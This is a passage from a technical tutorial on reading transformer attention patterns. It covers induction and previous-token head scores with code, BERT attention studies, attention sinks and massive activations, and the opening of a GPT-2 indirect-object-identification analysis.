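| cat | F P | C | | | | | |
| pen | F | P | C | | | | |
| sky | F | | P | C | | | |
| cat | F | D | I | P | C | | |
| pen | F | | D | I | P | C | |
| sky | F | | | D | I | P | C |

In the row for the second "cat", the induction head attends to "pen", which followed the first "cat". Each kind of head produces a stripe, and the D and I stripes lie further from the diagonal when the repeated text is longer. During the first copy, the duplicate-token and induction heads have no earlier occurrence to match. Their rows must still sum to 1, so the weight goes elsewhere, often to the first token.

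Several free viewers draw patterns in a notebook. CircuitsVis shows a small grid for each head above the text, and pointing at a token colours the other tokens by their weight. With the `text` and `pattern` recorded in the previous section, it takes one call:

```python
import circuitsvis as cv

cv.attention.attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(text), attention=pattern[0])
```

BertViz prints the text in two columns and joins the tokens with lines, which are darker for larger weights. Lines work well for a single sentence, but stripes are much easier to spot in a grid. Fixing the colour scale at 0 to 1 helps with any plotting tool. Many tools otherwise stretch the colours to the largest value, which can make a head whose largest weight is 0.05 look as focused as one that reaches 0.9.

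### The recurring shapes

A line just below the diagonal indicates a previous-token head. This head gives each position information about the token before it, which helps with words the tokenizer has split and, as explained below, with repeating earlier text. Heads can attend at other distances too. Penzai's *Induction Heads in Gemma 7B* (2024), a tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, describes one in the model's second layer that attends two tokens back.

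A line parallel to the diagonal in an attention pattern may reflect very little about the text. Many recent models use rotary position embedding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the score depends on the two original vectors and the distance between their positions. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) proves that if a head's queries and keys change little from one token to the next, its scores stay nearly the same when both positions move one step along. A high score at one distance therefore repeats along a line parallel to the diagonal. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) found heads like this in open models. Their queries and keys were almost identical across tokens, so distance determined most of the variation in the scores, and the lines persisted on prompts unlike the training data.

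Weight on the diagonal means that a position attends to its own token. The head then moves no information between positions, though it can still transform the information already at each one.

A vertical stripe in the first column is an attention sink. It usually results from how the softmax works rather than from anything about the first word, as the next section explains. A vertical stripe further to the right means that many later positions attend to the same token, often a comma or a full stop.

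Attention from a token to its earlier occurrence, such as from the second mention of a name to the first, suggests a duplicate-token head. An induction head's cells are one column to the right of these. For both heads, the cells are scattered in ordinary text and line up into a stripe only when a whole passage repeats.

Some heads have attention patterns with no obvious shape. They may spread their weight over the whole text, which produces something close to an average of all the value vectors, or their pattern may depend on grammar or meaning and not form a simple line.

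### Early studies of BERT

Much of this catalogue comes from studies of BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT fills in missing words and reads in both directions, so its patterns have no empty triangle and it can have next-token heads as well. The version that researchers studied most has 12 layers with 12 heads each, the same as GPT-2 small.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Four heads put more than half their attention on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. Most heads put little attention on the current token. In layers 6 to 10, over half the attention went to the separator, a special token that marks the end of each part of the input. The separator usually appeared twice in 128 tokens, so it would have received about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly. Early layers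 instead put high attention on the special token at the start of the text, and the deepest layers put high attention on full stops and commas.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads track grammatical relations. For each word, they took the other word with the largest attention weight as the head's prediction and compared it with human annotations. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, while the best fixed-position rule, always picking the word two places to the left, reached 40.0%. Another linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, against 51.7% for the best such rule. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head reached 70.4%, but always picking the next word gave 70.2%, so a head's accuracy is hard to interpret without this baseline. No single head did well on grammatical relations in general.

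They ran the same kind of test on coreference, where the task is to find an earlier mention of the same person or thing. The best head was right 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention with the same main word gave 52%, and a system with four hand-written rules gave 69%.

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention patterns by shape. They labelled about 400 by hand as vertical, diagonal, a mix of the two, block-shaped or irregular, then trained an image classifier to label the rest. Between 32% and 61% were irregular, depending on the task they had fine-tuned the model for. They regarded this as an upper limit on the share of heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond neighbouring words and separators.

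They had also suspected that the vertical stripes marked linguistically important words, such as nouns, verbs or negations. When they measured the attention to each kind of word, the stripes came almost entirely from the special tokens. Some heads attended more to nouns or negations after the further training, but those weights were negligible compared with the weights on the special tokens.

### Turning a shape into a number

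A head score is usually the average weight in the cells where an ideal head would put it. For a text of n tokens t_1 to t_n, the previous-token score is the average of the line just below the diagonal:

previous = 1/(n − 1) · Σ A_(i, i−1), with i running from 2 to n

For the other two scores, let R be the set of positions whose token has occurred before. At each of these positions, add up the weight on the earlier copies, or on the tokens that came after them, and average the results:

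duplicate = 1/|R| · Σ_(i in R) Σ_j A_(i, j), over all j < i with t_j = t_i

induction = 1/|R| · Σ_(i in R) Σ_j A_(i, j+1), over all j < i − 1 with t_j = t_i

All three scores lie between 0 and 1. They become simpler when the text is a passage of L different tokens followed by an exact copy. Each token in the copy then has one earlier occurrence, exactly L places back:

duplicate = 1/L · Σ A_(i, i−L), with i running from L + 1 to 2L

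induction = 1/L · Σ A_(i, i−L+1), over the same i

In the "cat pen sky" example, L is 3. If a head's weights in the three cells marked I are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, its induction score is 0.7.

Heads with different attention patterns can have the same average score. A head that puts half its attention on the previous token in every row has a previous-token score of 0.5, and so does a head that puts all its attention there in half the rows and none in the rest. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a definition that distinguishes them. The weight at a given distance must reach a threshold, such as 0.9, in a large enough share of the rows. If the required share is half, only the second head passes.

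The library includes a detector for all three shapes, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*. It compares a head's pattern with an ideal one, either built in or supplied by the researcher. The detector can multiply the two tables cell by cell, which measures the weight in the expected places, or take their absolute differences, which also counts weight elsewhere as an error. The researcher can exclude attention to the first token, which matters for a head that attends to that token in most rows and does something specific in the rest.

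### Finding an induction head in GPT-2 small

TransformerLens uses the repeated-text method to look for induction heads in GPT-2 small. The experiment uses ten sequences of 100 tokens, each made of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. The model predicts the first 50 tokens very badly because they are random. Its predictions become very good at the halfway point, so something in the model must be using the first copy to predict the second.

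Number the positions from 0 to 99. The token at position 50 is the same as the one at position 0, so an induction head at position 50 should attend to position 1. At position 51 it should attend to position 2, and so on. The distance is always 49, and the score is the average weight on the position 49 back:

```python
import torch

L = 50
first = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, L))
tokens = torch.cat([first, first], dim=1)         # 10 texts of 100 tokens

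names = [f"blocks.{n}.attn.hook_pattern" for n in range(12)]
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=names)

scores = torch.zeros(12, 12)                      # layer, head
for n in range(12):
    stripe = cache[names[n]].diagonal(offset=1 - L, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
    scores[n] = stripe[..., 1:].mean(dim=(0, 2))
```

The slice `1:` drops the first cell of the stripe, which holds the attention from position 49 to position 0. Position 49 is the last token of the first copy, so it doesn't repeat anything. The original code keeps this cell, which can shift a score by at most 0.02.

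A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. In the resulting 12 by 12 map, head L5H5 stands out with an extremely high score. On a shorter text of 20 random tokens followed by their copy, its attention pattern has a clear stripe 19 places back, which confirms the reading.

The tokens are random to rule out other explanations for where a head attends. In a news article, a head might attend from a second "Michael" to an earlier "Jordan" because the two words often appear together in the training data, so a copying head that favours plausible next words could pass for an induction head. In a random sequence, no token is a plausible continuation of another, and only the repetition identifies the right position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences for this reason.

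### How two heads complete a repeated sequence

An induction head has to attend to a token because of what came before that token. One head cannot do this alone in the first layer, where the key at "Jordan" contains information about "Jordan" and its position but nothing about "Michael". It needs an earlier head to supply that information. Take a text that contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again:

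1. At "Jordan", a previous-token head attends to "Michael" and writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Michael".
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from the stream. The key at "Jordan" now reflects the preceding "Michael".
3. At the second "Michael", the induction head's query matches keys that have "Michael" as the preceding token, so the score for "Jordan" is high.
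4. The head's OV circuit copies "Jordan" to the current position and raises the logit for "Jordan" as the next token.

This is K-composition because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing induction. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that an earlier head, called a duplicate-token head, attends to the previous copy of the current token and retrieves that copy's position. The induction head's query then uses this position, moved forward by one, to attend to the token after that copy. The duplicate-token head replaces the previous-token head, and the composition runs through the query. Both mechanisms produce the same stripe, so we can't tell from L5H5's induction score which one it uses.

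In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported how closely heads in small two-layer models without MLP layers follow the ideal patterns. Removing a head raises the model's loss, the usual measure of its prediction error. Keeping the previous-token head but giving it a perfect previous-token pattern eliminated 99% of that rise, so the pattern describes the head almost completely. For the induction head, a simple pattern (attend to exact matches and to the first token) eliminated only about 65%. Letting the pattern also match on the last two tokens eliminated another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

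### What Olsson and colleagues measured

Induction heads became well known because of the claim that they might be responsible for most in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" scored the heads of 34 models repeatedly during training. Its prefix-matching score is the induction score on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A second score measures copying, the other half of the paper's definition of an induction head, by how much a head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with other tokens.

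In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared suddenly and early in training. In the larger models, this happened after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In-context learning jumped over the same period, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump.

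This shows that induction heads and in-context learning develop together. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the preceding token's key, which lets a single layer perform induction. With this change, one-layer models also made the jump, and two-layer models made it earlier. When the researchers removed heads one at a time from the small models, they found that almost all the in-context learning in those without MLP layers came from induction heads.

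They did not remove heads from their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each from training, compared with 200 for the small ones. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
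| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is correlational. The most serious alternative, which Olsson and colleagues raise themselves, is that the jump in in-context learning happens when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would then appear together with many other two-head mechanisms, and in a large model those might contribute more to in-context learning.

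Their examples also show induction failing. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The models were worse at predicting this "Potter" after the jump than before it, because they predicted "Dursley" again.

### The same search in newer models

The repeated-text test needs only attention patterns, so it works on almost any model with attention. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) scored every head of OPT-66B, Meta's 66-billion-parameter model. Heads that mattered for learning a task from examples in the prompt generally had higher prefix-matching scores than heads that mattered for doing the task without examples. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did the same for Llama 3 8B. About 30 of its 1,024 heads (3%) scored 0.3 or more, and a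 few scored as high as 0.98.

Random text sometimes has to be chosen with care. Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, behaves erratically on tokens drawn at random from its whole vocabulary. The test in Penzai therefore used 20 random digits followed by the same 20 digits, and averaged each head's attention weight on the token 19 places back. The candidates included L5H0, L14H15, L20H13, L21H2 and L21H5. About six of the ten highest-scoring heads attended sharply to the right digit, and the others attended less sharply.

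Because there are only ten digits, some repeat by chance within the first copy. Several of the candidate heads responded to these repeats by attending weakly to the token that had followed the digit's earlier occurrence. This is good evidence that they match tokens and do not simply look 19 places back. The chance repeats may also explain why the heads became strongly active only one or two digits into the second copy. The tutorial suggests that another part of the model may suppress them until the sequence is clearly repeating.

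Other attention patterns carry over to Qwen3-0.6B as well. Yu and colleagues, whose recording system the previous section described, examined the model's 448 heads on an unfinished sentence that begins with "While John and Mary", later repeats John's name, and stops just before the name of the person John gives a notebook to. Head L2H2 attends from a repeated name back to its first occurrence, as a duplicate-token head should. Head L19H4 attends to "While" from every position. Because "While" is the first token, this is a first-column stripe and doesn't show that the head responds to the word itself.

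They found both heads by eye on a single prompt and did not score them. The first-column stripe is convincing because every row shows it. The case for L2H2 is weaker because a short sentence has very few repeated tokens. Running the duplicate-token score on repeated random text would be a quick check.

Models that handle very long texts also have retrieval heads, which find a relevant passage far back in the text and copy from it. Researchers usually look for them by hiding an unusual sentence in a long document and asking the model about it. While the model writes its answer, they record which token gets each head's largest weight. A head scores a point when that token belongs to the hidden sentence and is also the token the model is about to write:

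retrieval = hidden tokens copied this way / all tokens in the hidden sentence

This resembles the induction score, but the text is ordinary language and the question does not have to repeat the words just before the answer. A head can therefore retrieve the sentence without an exact match.

### What a score misses

A score detects only the attention pattern it was designed to measure. The induction score counts exact repetitions of a token, but some heads match tokens on something less literal, such as meaning. An article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that induction heads in later layers begin to match this way, and that the induction score is still useful but does not measure this behavior.

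The induction score can also be too high. A head that always attended 49 places back would get a perfect score in the GPT-2 experiment without matching anything. This problem would actually occur in the "cat pen sky" example, where Gemma's two-back head would put attention in every cell marked I. Repeating the test with passages of different lengths solves the problem, because only a true induction head's stripe moves with the length.

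An attention pattern doesn't show what a head does with the token it finds. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* treats a high prefix-matching score as sufficient to identify an induction head. But in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attend to the right position and then lower that token's logit. These are not induction heads by their definition, but a researcher who looked only at attention patterns would have counted them. Measuring copying separately catches such cases, though a low copying score isn't conclusive either. One head that helps their largest model translate scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, probably because later layers process its output.

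The 0.3 cut-off used for Llama 3 8B is also a choice, because scores form a continuum with no natural break there. A high score on random tokens doesn't show that the head matters for any particular prompt; only an intervention can test that.

Low scores are even less informative. The BERT head that links direct objects to their verbs would probably score low on all three formulas, because the verb can be any number of words away and usually isn't a repeated token. Random tokens also have no grammatical links between verbs and objects for the head to detect. Clark and colleagues found it only because they had sentences in which people had marked the objects and verbs.

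## Why a large attention weight can move little information

An attention pattern shows how a head divides its attention, but not how much the head receives from each position. The head's output at query position i is a sum, and key position j supplies this part of it:

c_ij = A_ij · f(x_j), where f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j

The pattern contains only the weight A_ij. The other factor is the vector at position j after the head's OV circuit has transformed it, and this vector can be long or short. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and a verb a weight of 0.1. If the comma's transformed vector has length 0.1 and the verb's has length 5, their contributions have these lengths:

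comma: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

verb: 0.1 × 5 = 0.5

The verb contributes more than five times as much as the comma, although the verb would barely show up on a heat map of the attention pattern. In an extreme case of this, found in many real models, most heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text but move almost no information from it.

### Weighting a pattern by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing each attention weight with the length of c_ij, a method they call norm-based analysis. The activation cache already holds what this needs:

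```python
n = 5                                              # layer
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
v = cache[f"blocks.{n}.attn.hook_v"][0]            # position, head, 64
f = torch.einsum("khd,hdm->hkm", v, model.W_O[n])  # head, position, 768
pattern = cache[f"blocks.{n}.attn.hook_pattern"][0]
weighted = pattern * f.norm(dim=-1)[:, None, :]
```

The result has the same shape as the pattern, so the same viewers can draw it, but its rows no longer sum to 1.

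Clark and colleagues had found, using Wikipedia passages, that over half the attention in BERT's middle layers went to the separator token. Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT on the same passages. Measured by length, the separator contributed little, as did the start token, commas and full stops. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was almost zero (−0.06).

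Clark and colleagues had guessed that a head attends to the separator to do nothing when it finds nothing relevant. The short vectors support this guess, because a large weight on an ordinary vector would have changed the output. BERT also reduces the influence of common words, mostly by giving them shorter vectors. With special tokens and punctuation excluded, a word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the length of its vector and only 0.28 with its attention weight.

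Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a German-to-English translation model and used its attention to guess which German word each English word came from. Guesses based on vector length matched human annotations better than guesses based on attention weight alone.

Length is an imperfect measure too, because contributions can cancel. If two positions contribute (2, 0) and (−2, 0.1), both look important, but their sum is only (0, 0.1). A long vector can also point in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction. Direct logit attribution, covered in the next section, deals with this by measuring the effect on a particular logit.

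The lengths also depend on the recording's settings. When TransformerLens folds the value biases into the output bias, as it does in compatibility mode, the lengths change but the model's output does not. The lengths are therefore comparable only between recordings made with the same settings.

### How much attention the first token gets

An attention sink is a position that receives much attention weight regardless of its content. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They ran Llama 2 7B on texts of 4,096 tokens and found that, above the two lowest layers, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first token.

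Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned this into a score. They average the weights in a head's first column and count the head as a sink head if the average exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models:

| Model | Threshold | Share of heads that are sink heads |
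|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.3 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

The two studies used different texts as well as different thresholds, so the figures are only comparable within each study.

The attention sink depends little on the meaning of the first token. On random tokens, 70% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and 91% of those in Llama 3 8B were still sink heads. Repeating a single token made the sink disappear in Llama but not in GPT-2 XL. Llama encodes position only by rotating queries and keys, and adds no position vector to the residual stream, so every copy of the token has the same residual stream as the first and the attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2 instead adds a different position vector to each copy.

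### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no position holds relevant information. The first token is a convenient place for the leftover weight because every later position can attend to it.

Suppose a head at position 100 uses the first token as a sink, giving it a score of 8 and the other 99 positions a score of 0. The first token gets e^8 / (e^8 + 99), or about 97% of the attention. If its transformed vector has length 0.1 and the others have length 5, the head's output has a length of at most 0.26. Without the sink, the head would average the other 99 vectors, and the output could have a length of up to 5. If one of those positions matches the query and scores 12, it gets 98% of the weight, so the head can still move information from that position despite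 the sink.

Barbero and colleagues describe a real head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In their example, the start token's value vector was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

Gu and colleagues tested whether a sink's value has to be small. They trained models of about 60 million parameters in which every head had an extra learned key with a fixed value. When the value was zero, 73% of heads used the extra key as a sink and none used the first token. When the value had a length of 20, so that using the extra key as a sink would add a large vector to the output, only 2% of heads did so, and 26% used the first token instead.

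The sink contributes little, but removing it from a trained model can make the model's predictions much worse. To save memory, Xiao and colleagues let Llama 2 13B attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered, not their meaning. In the invented example, deleting the first token multiplies every other weight by 31, so the head writes a large vector instead of almost nothing.

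If the text begins with a fixed start token, the causal mask gives a stronger reason not to read meaning into the first column of the attention pattern. The first position can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every run. A head that attends there receives the same vector for every text, so that vector can't carry information about the text, though it may have a large norm and the model may need it.

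### Massive activations

The residual stream at a sink contains a few enormous numbers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found up to four in Llama 2 7B, among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short text. The largest was about 2,000, while the median of all the numbers was 0.2. The enormous numbers appeared in two fixed dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they appeared only at the first token.

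Setting the four numbers to zero in the layer where they first appear cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over other texts had no measurable effect, so the model relies on them as constants.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how massive activations lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models:

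1. The first token attends only to itself, so each head's weight there is always 1. The early attention layers push the residual stream in roughly the same direction whatever the token is.
2. An early MLP layer greatly amplifies that direction and writes the massive activations. In all seven models they tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered this when placed first.
3. Later layers add much smaller numbers, so the massive activations persist until a layer near the end cancels them.
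4. Before each attention layer, normalization scales the whole vector down. Only the massive activations remain noticeable, so almost any first token now gives the same vector.
5. Each head therefore sees a nearly constant key at this position, and in many heads training has aligned the queries with it.

Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's keys are shorter than average, but its attention scores are high because those keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Its values are also much shorter than average.

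*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the second step to a single number in the MLP layer's input, which controls whether massive activations form. The order of events also fits this account, since *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2 and in the same layer as the sink in Llama.

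Sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. Adding a normalization step after each attention and MLP layer reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sink heads fell only from 46% to 45%. Replacing normalization with a function that acts on each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153, and the share of sink heads rose to 61%. Papers still often describe massive activations as the cause of attention sinks, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) repeats the claim. That may be true of standard models, but these experiments show that sinks can form in other ways.

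### What sinks are for

Researchers mostly agree that a sink lets a head do very little. They disagree about why models need this so often.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink mixes in little from other positions, so it slows this process. As evidence, they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they had removed the start token. They also report that the larger Llama 3.1 models have more sink heads, and that small models they trained on longer texts developed more sinks.

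The Gemma experiment is hard to interpret because removing the start token may simply break the model. Barbero and colleagues found that this happened in small models trained with a start token always in first place. Without the token, the share of sink heads fell from 91% to almost zero and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the right token got about 1/130 of its former probability. Models trained without a start token fixed in first place used whatever token came first as the sink. Under ordinary causal masking, adding a start token left the share of sink heads at 65%. In a model that could attend only within the current document and had seen a start token before each document in training, adding the token raised the share from 50% to 83%. The loss barely changed in either case.

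Sun, Canziani and colleagues instead describe sinks as a substitute for a gate, which would let a model reduce a head's output directly. When they gave each head a gate that depended on the current residual stream, the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 6%, and the models predicted text equally well. With gates that could not respond to the input, the share stayed above 40%. This is good evidence that models need an adjustable way to reduce a head's output, and that a sink is only one way to provide it. It doesn't refute the over-mixing account, since a closed gate also stops a head from mixing information.

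They add that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby tokens. When they trained a model only on predictions that had at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share of sink heads fell to 13%. The two groups got different results when training on short texts. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in models trained on 128 tokens at a time, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in 42% of heads with a maximum of 256 tokens. The models differed greatly in size (120 million and 7 billion parameters) and in the amount of training, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

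A third account is that sinks supply a constant. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens in Llama 2 7B added nearly the same vector at every query position, and similar vectors for different texts. Attention to these tokens therefore added a bias, much like the bias vectors that engineers build into other layers.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, show that one model can contain more than one kind of sink. They studied vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of tokens. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them did almost nothing. Others had value vectors of normal length and added a similar vector at every position, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe in the heat maps, but setting the value vectors to zero made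 little difference for the first kind and changed the model's final representations for the second.

In a vision transformer, broadcasting could in principle spread information about the whole image, because without a causal mask any patch can collect information from the others. The start token of a GPT-style model can attend only to itself, so it can broadcast only a constant. But a full stop in the middle of a text can gather information from everything before it, so a sink there may do more than absorb leftover attention.

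### Models built to avoid sinks

Several designs give heads another way to do nothing, and each changes what a pattern means:

| Design | Effect on attention patterns |
|---|---|
| Learned sink token at the start of every text | The first column stays strong, but never belongs to a real word |
| Learned key in each head, with a learned or zero value | The weights on real tokens sum to less than 1, and the rest goes to the extra key |
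| An extra 1 in the softmax denominator | Rows sum to less than 1 |
| Sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately | Rows have no fixed sum |
| Gate on each head's output | Rows sum to 1, but a closed gate can cancel all of them |

In Gu and colleagues' small models, learned keys with a zero value completely replaced the first token as the attention sink, and the models predicted text as well as before. Sigmoid attention removed the sink from the small models. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it cut the share of sink heads from 45% to 2%, while the loss rose slightly from 3.07 to 3.10. When Gu and colleagues rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the small models had sinks again. This is the most direct evidence that sinks form at least partly because attention weights must sum to 1.

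The extra 1 in the denominator acts like an additional position with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If three real positions each have a score of −3, the ordinary softmax gives each a third of the attention. With the extra 1, each gets 0.04, and the head outputs almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues found this less effective than a learned sink token, because the small model they trained with it still used early tokens as sinks to some extent.

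Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in models of up to 15 billion parameters. Their best version multiplies each number in a head's mixture of values by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the residual stream at the query position. It cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated models also predicted text slightly better and coped better with texts longer than those they had trained on, so it is hard to argue that large models need sinks as such.

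Patterns from a gated model look cleaner but are easier to misread. In an ordinary model, large weights in the first column are a sign that a head is doing little. A gated head can put a weight of 0.9 on a relevant word whose vector has length 5, then multiply the result by 0.02. The contribution has length 0.09, the same as the comma's at the start of this section, but the pattern doesn't include the gate that made it so small. A researcher has to record the gate too and include it when computing lengths.

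The row-sum check described earlier also needs adjusting for these designs. In a model with a learned sink key, a row that sums to 0.3 may be correct, provided the missing 0.7 went to that key.

### When to hide the first column

Many researchers leave out the first column when they plot an attention pattern. This is reasonable when looking for other shapes, since weights near 0.95 in that column make the rest of the plot look blank. It is safest when the text begins with a start token, because the column then doesn't show attention to any word. If the text begins with a real word, the head may be attending to that word for its meaning. Adding a start token and running the text again usually shows whether it is. If the weight moves to the start token, it was sink attention.

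Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 is riskier because it can make a nearly inactive head seem to have a clear preference. Suppose a row has 0.97 on the first token, 0.02 on "Eiffel" and 0.01 on "Tower". After rescaling, "Eiffel" has 0.67 and "Tower" has 0.33. Narrowing the colour scale instead shows the same shapes and keeps the true values readable. A head score that excludes the first column should likewise come with the average weight that remained.

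Hiding the column also hides when a head is active. Gemma's apostrophe head is active in exactly the rows where the first-column weight drops. Plotting 1 − A_i1 for each query position i, where A_i1 is the weight on the first token, is a quick way to find such rows in a long text.

Hiding the first column of an attention map leaves sinks elsewhere in the text visible. In Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, massive activations also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of", so attention to these words may have nothing to do with grammar. Diffusion language models generate text by filling in many positions over repeated steps. Their sinks move from one step to the next (*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026), so no single column is the right one to hide.

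Weighting the attention pattern by vector length is often better than hiding parts of it. A sink with a short vector then fades, whatever its position. A sink that stays bright is adding something substantial, and comparing its vector across several texts will show whether it adds the same thing each time.

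## Locating the heads behind one prediction

A head score shows what kind of pattern a head produces, but not which predictions the head contributes to. To find that out, researchers start from something the model does and look for the heads that contributed to it. A much-studied case is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary".

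Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the person who receives the bag is the indirect object of "gave". A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small does this, mostly by changing activations and measuring the effect. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* finds many of the same heads more quickly, and its first steps need only a cached run.

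### Eight prompts in four pairs

The demo runs each of four sentences twice, once with each name in the gap. The right answer is always the other name. The table gives each prompt's logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

| Sentence | Right name comes second | Right name comes first |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the shops, … gave the bag to | Mary: 3.34 | John: 3.20 |
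| When Tom and James went to the park, … gave the ball to | James: 3.80 | Tom: 2.71 |
| When Dan and Sid went to the shops, … gave an apple to | Sid: 5.28 | Dan: 1.72 |
| After Martin and Amy went to the park, … gave a drink to | Amy: 5.77 | Martin: 2.60 |

With the start token, every prompt has 15 tokens. Counting from zero, the two people are at positions 2 and 4, the repeated name is at 10, and the model makes its prediction at 14. This alignment lets a researcher average an activation or an attention pattern over all eight prompts. It is also why every name has to be a single token. A two-token name would shift everything after it by one place, and the model would need two predictions to produce it. (The tokenizer attaches the preceding space to a word, so the token to look up is " Mary", not "Mary".)

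Swapping the names guards against preferences unrelated to the task. As described earlier, GPT-2 small gives "John" a fixed bonus 1.30 larger than the one for "Mary". Without that gap, the two differences for the first sentence would be 4.64 and 1.90 instead of 3.34 and 3.20, but their average would still be 3.27.

The swap also changes whether the right name comes first or second. In all four pairs, the difference is larger, by about 2 on average, when the right name comes second. Four pairs are too few to show whether the order or the names themselves cause this. But if the right name had always come second, GPT-2 small would have looked much better at the task than it is.

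In these prompts, the repeated name is always four places before the last token, so a head that looks four places back would have the same attention pattern as one that looks for a repeated name. Wang and colleagues varied their prompts more, with 15 templates and 100 first names, but every prompt describes two people and something that one gives or says to the other. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers usually find such mechanisms with one narrow prompt format, so it is unclear whether the model uses the same heads when the format changes.

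### Why the logit difference is the measure

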